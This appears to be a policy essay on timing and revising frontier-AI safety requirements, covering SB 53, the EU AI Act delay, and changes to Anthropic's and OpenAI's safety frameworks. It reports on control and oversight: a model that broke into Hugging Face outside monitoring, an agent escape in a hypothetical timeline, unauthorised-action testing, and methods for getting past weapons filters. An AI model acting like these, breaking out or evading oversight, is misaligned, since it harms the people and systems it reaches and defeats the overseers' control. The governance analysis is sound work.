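California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial.

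If a developer lets an existing model control a web browser without changing its weights, the Code would probably require the developer to reassess the model before release, since a new tool can materially change what the model can do. In California, that would depend on the developer's own definition of which changes count. Aircraft manufacturers also classify their own changes, but they work from a definition of "major" and published examples, and a regulator can overrule them.

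OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets both sets of rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must update its reports if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, and it reviews the framework at least once a year. The processes apply to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both are reporting duties, so neither would have stopped the July break-in.

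### How far the comparison with reactors and aircraft holds

Much of the nuclear and aviation procedure applies directly to frontier AI. A developer can date its baseline, list everything in it, name the exact version in the safety case and grade each change. In some ways its job is easier than that of a nuclear operator such as EDF, which could not keep a spare copy of Flamanville 3 as it was in 2008. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the developer can test a frozen version for months while work continues on another, and it can restore an old version in hours.

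The order of the work transfers less well from reactors to AI. Reactor engineers design a plant to meet set requirements, and an inspector can learn from the drawings most of what the finished plant will be like. A frontier developer's plans before training specify how to make the model, but the developer has to discover what the resulting model is like. A freeze at that point can support a decision about whether the containment is good enough to begin training, but not a claim that the finished model will be safe.

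A reactor poses no radioactive hazard until fuel is loaded, so regulators set hold points before that step. A frontier model can cause harm as soon as someone runs it with access to other computers, possibly during the test meant to show whether it is dangerous. Flight testing is therefore a closer comparison than design assessment. The FAA lets manufacturers fly aircraft it has not yet certified, but it limits who may be on board and generally keeps the aircraft away from densely populated areas. Isolation similarly limits the harm a model in training can do, but the developer has to know roughly what the model can reach, and OpenAI was wrong about this in July.

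The length of a review is also a difficulty. Steps 2 and 3 of Britain's reactor assessment nominally take three years, and a frontier developer would probably replace its model several times in that period. A review that finishes before the next model replaces the current one has to be far shorter, so it will depend heavily on evidence the developer gathered during training and on tests agreed before the model existed.

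## When should policy requirements for AI be fixed or revised?

If reviews of frontier models have to be short, developers and regulators must decide what to require of a model, and agree on many of the tests, before it exists. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

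The European Union faced the first half of the dilemma with its AI Act. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add a chapter on such models while negotiating the rest.

The second half applies less clearly to AI. A developer can withdraw a model in hours, but it cannot recall weights it has published, and its customers may rely on the model for their businesses. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they would notice quickly and could correct easily.

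### What late changes cost

Developers need to know requirements early enough to design for them. The best evidence on late changes comes from weapons programmes. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that 63% of the programmes that supplied data had changed their requirements after development began. Development costs had grown by 72% in those programmes, compared with 11% in the others.

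That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a programme already in trouble is more likely to change its requirements. A RAND study of 35 mature programmes, published the same year, found that growth in requirements added about 13% to costs, while changes in the number of units ordered added about 22%. Late requirements are expensive, but they are not the main reason big programmes overrun.

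A late change would often cost an AI developer less than it would cost a shipbuilder, because the developer can meet many new requirements with a filter or some fine-tuning. The exception is a late requirement about pretraining, such as leaving certain biology texts out of the data, which may force the developer to repeat pretraining, the most expensive step. It therefore makes sense to settle requirements for training data first and leave those for filters until later.

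Fixed requirements also make results comparable. If developers test each new model differently, they can't tell from the results whether models are getting safer. A developer that improves a test can limit this problem by running both the old and new versions on at least one model.

### How quickly details go out of date

Anthropic has published nine versions of its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks since September 2023, and the latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), logs the changes. The first version told testers to spend 1% of a model's training compute on drawing out its abilities and to leave a sixfold safety margin before the next danger level. Anthropic dropped both numbers 13 months later because it had found that new research could make such specifics outdated and that the science of testing could not yet justify a precise margin. It also stopped requiring a full assessment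 every three months, because the schedule led teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

Hazards can also appear where a requirement does not apply. Before July 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

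### Fixing the goal and leaving the means open

One compromise is to fix the part of a requirement that is least likely to go out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) distinguishes principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe, from rules, such as a duty to run a particular test for dangerous capabilities. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer, but developers cannot be sure what will satisfy them, and regulators need expert staff to judge compliance.

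Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and writing more specific rules as understanding improves. They treat who should write a requirement as a separate question from how specific it should be. For example, a legislature could set the goal and leave a regulator or standards body to choose the tests. The right level of detail can also vary by subject. Guarding a model's weights is partly ordinary computer security, which already has well-tested rules, but nobody has an equally settled test for deception.

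A safety case is one way to enforce a goal without prescribing how to meet it. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases work better than rules when good rules are hard to write and slow to change, when developers know far more than regulators, and when the risk is high. It also helps if there are only a few developers and they can afford the work. They think most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI.

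They also list drawbacks for a regulator. Outsiders can check compliance with a short public rule more easily than they can check a long, partly secret argument. Different reviewers may judge similar cases differently, and a bad case may pass. A regulator that never has to write rules may also come to rely on the companies for expertise.

Developers sometimes can't test directly whether a system meets a safety goal. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a system's risk is unacceptable if it has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. By the rule of three, showing directly that a system is below that limit would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. So the developer has to argue from things it can test, such as whether the model can help with a particular step in making a weapon, and somebody still has to decide what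 result is good enough.

Anthropic's policy used to list the controls the company would need at future levels of capability. The company came to consider these lists "overly rigid" and now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. It concedes that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and says it would probably be best for outside bodies to judge. Without outside judges, the fixed goal of low risk does little to constrain a company that wants to release a model.

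### Setting pass marks before testing

By the time a model is ready for its final tests, the developer has spent a lot of money on it and has a strong incentive to conclude that it passes. Medical researchers face a similar temptation. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. From 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only 2 of 25 trials reported one. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but choosing the measure afterwards very likely made a difference to the earlier results.

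In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It argued that a predefined test may miss a new risk or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

If the agreed tests were a minimum, the developer could add tests for new risks after seeing the model, but could not remove any or lower a pass mark. If a test is too strict, someone not responsible for the release could grant an exception and publish the reason. These rules would sometimes delay a safe model, but that seems acceptable.

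Ambiguous results are harder to deal with. In its account of the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

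A developer can decide in advance what to do when tests are inconclusive. OpenAI did something like this with Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability, and it tightened security. Its framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If OpenAI had waited until it confirmed the level on 1 September, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker controls.

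### Reviews, triggers and transition periods

AI regulators could fix requirements by date, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, but review them more often, every six or twelve months. They could also publish a list of events that would reopen a requirement sooner, such as a serious incident, a new way around a common safeguard, or an ability that existing tests do not cover. Anthropic had trouble with assessments every three months, which suggests that a very short cycle is counterproductive.

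Urgent changes need a separate route. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided task by task what could resume. It also required monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

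A notice period would have been absurd in that case. But if urgent changes need no notice, officials and managers will be tempted to call ordinary changes urgent. One safeguard is to make each urgent requirement expire after, say, six months unless the regulator adopts it through the normal procedure.

Another problem is how to treat products already in use. The AI Act gave providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 two years to comply. It exempts most high-risk systems (such as software that ranks job applicants) that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it rewards them for selling a product just before the deadline and then leaving it unchanged, even if it needs improvement.

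A transition period with an end date avoids this. For frontier models, the period should be much shorter than two years, because many of them would be obsolete by then.

### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted to streamline EU law, reduce compliance costs and encourage innovation, according to CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) adds that the amendment addressed "acknowledged implementation challenges". The main one was the delay in technical standards that companies needed as a guide to compliance.

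| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software for hiring or assessing credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* explains that the Commission's original proposal linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards and support tools. The dates in the table would have been the latest possible start dates. The final text made them fixed, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, reported. Such a trigger would have matched the reason for the delay, but companies could not have planned around an unknown date. It would also have given companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly.

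According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the amendment introduced bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. The EU acted quickly on a harm that people were already suffering, while postponing duties that companies did not yet know how to meet.

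The EU published the final text postponing the AI Act deadline on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline, as Cooley records. Until then the old date was still the law, and it would have applied automatically if the negotiations had run past it, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026*. Careful developers therefore had to prepare for August, even though those who gambled on the delay ended up benefiting.

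Most of the early compliance work is still useful. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* relays advice from AscentAI, a seller of compliance services, that companies still have to list their AI systems, classify them and work out which rules apply. National Law Review likewise warns against treating the amendment as a broad pause. At an interest rate of 8%, spending €1 million on compliance 16 months earlier than required costs a company about €110,000. It could lose more if the standards differ from what it guessed.

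Supporters of the delay can argue that, without standards, every company would have interpreted the duties differently, and wrong guesses would have hurt small companies most. Opponents, including civil society groups, can reply that job applicants and borrowers must wait another 16 months for protection. The delay also rewards companies that did not prepare and makes the next deadline less believable.

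The EU was probably right to postpone, given how late the standards were, but it handled the postponement badly. Legislators could have written into the original Act what would happen if the standards were late, or settled the new date a year earlier. Even with the new dates, if the standards are not ready by late 2027, the EU will again have to choose between postponing the duties and enforcing them before companies know how to meet them.

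### Companies revise their own frameworks

A company can change its own safety framework much faster than the EU can amend a law. Four revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI came within three weeks of a major model release.

| Revision | What changed | Nearest major release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Dropped tests specified in advance; the ability to replicate autonomously now prompted more testing instead of stronger safeguards | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later |
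| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk; let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | o3 and o4-mini, 1 day later |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | No longer required its next security level to stop sophisticated insiders | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; removed a threshold for automating AI research | Claude Opus 4.6, 19 days earlier |

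Some of this timing could be chance. If a company releases a major model every two months, about two-thirds of all dates fall within three weeks of a release. But three of these revisions came in the eight days before a release, which is harder to attribute to chance. The companies may simply have wanted their rules up to date before applying them. Anthropic said it made the May 2025 change because the misuse it feared would involve large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not a few employees stealing the model. That reason is plausible, but Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under that security level, and outsiders had eight days to consider the weaker version.

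The threshold for automating AI research has changed most often. From March 2025, Anthropic's policy set this threshold at a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

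Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 and kept only a much higher one, for AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI. It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July. In its example, if normal progress multiplies effective computing power by nine in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81 in a year. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the model does not count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the idea has been hard to turn into a usable definition.

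Version 3.0 also removed language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The company attributed the change to the ambiguous thresholds, slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the strictest security levels alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

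Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give the fullest outside assessment. They worry that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic also sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. However, the old policy already had an escape clause, and it gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold that triggered burdensome requirements. Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards, and it began publishing regular reports on overall risk. Williams and Freund conclude that being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company would not keep.

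They are right, but that does not justify changing a promise without notice. Anthropic's board approves each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. The company could instead give a month's notice and hold any model already in testing to the stricter of the old and new versions. That would remove most of the suspicion with little downside. Version 3.4 already applies a related idea to risk reports, each of which now describes the company's models as of a stated date up to 30 days before publication, much like a reactor's design reference point.

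Some of Anthropic's public goals are easier to judge than its thresholds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for getting past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do this at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. The goal had a deadline of 1 January 2027 and specified how the comparison would be made. The company reported that it had met the goal in October. Anthropic was still judging its own work, but readers could compare the result with the goal's original wording.

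When Astra approached OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company left the threshold in place and accepted the delay. This is the best evidence so far that a threshold set in advance can bind a company when it matters. But eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI said it would revise the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. In late September, it was still working on a framework for safety cases in training. The company's capacity to apply its rules is also in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

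### A timetable for one model

Suppose a developer plans to start pretraining a model in March 2027 and release it in December. A regulator and the developer could fix the requirements in this order, starting with those that would be most expensive to change late.

| When | What they fix | What could reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027, before pretraining | The safety goal, the edition of the rules that applies, limits on the training data, isolation and monitoring | An escape at any developer, or an urgent change in the law |
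| June, end of pretraining | The capability thresholds, and what happens if tests cannot show whether the model has crossed one | An ability that no threshold covers |
| August, before the final tests | The tests and their pass marks | A fault in a test, confirmed by an outside reviewer |
| September, before staff use | The model's permissions, the length of the trial, and the failures that would end it | A new kind of failure, or a request to give the model another tool |
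| December, public release | The reference version, and the pass marks for updates | A serious incident, or a new way around the safeguards |
| June 2028, first routine review | The next edition of the rules, with six months for released models to comply | Urgent grounds only, until the next review |

The January edition of the rules would lapse if the developer had not released the model within 18 months. Otherwise a company could start many projects early just to lock in old rules.

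In August, the developer and regulator agree that the model must complete 3,000 test tasks without taking any unauthorised action. A clean result would support a claim of at most one such action per 1,000 tasks, with 95% confidence. The model takes two unauthorised actions, which supports a claim of only about 1 in 480. The developer cannot now argue that this rate is good enough, so it retrains the model and tests it on 3,000 fresh tasks. If the developer believes the grading software wrongly flagged the two actions, the outside reviewer checks them and a sample of the passes, because faulty software may also have missed violations.

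In October, another company's agents escape through a flaw in a widely used software tool. This is one of the events listed in January, so that day the regulator orders every developer to stop using the tool in training. The order expires in April 2028 unless the regulator adopts it through the normal procedure.

Suppose a standards body publishes a better test for deception in February 2028. The test has not revealed any immediate danger, so adopting it can wait for the routine review. The developer runs it alongside the old test for four months, and the regulator adopts it in June. The released model has until December 2028 to pass the new test. The developer's next model, which starts pretraining in July, has to meet the updated requirements from the beginning.
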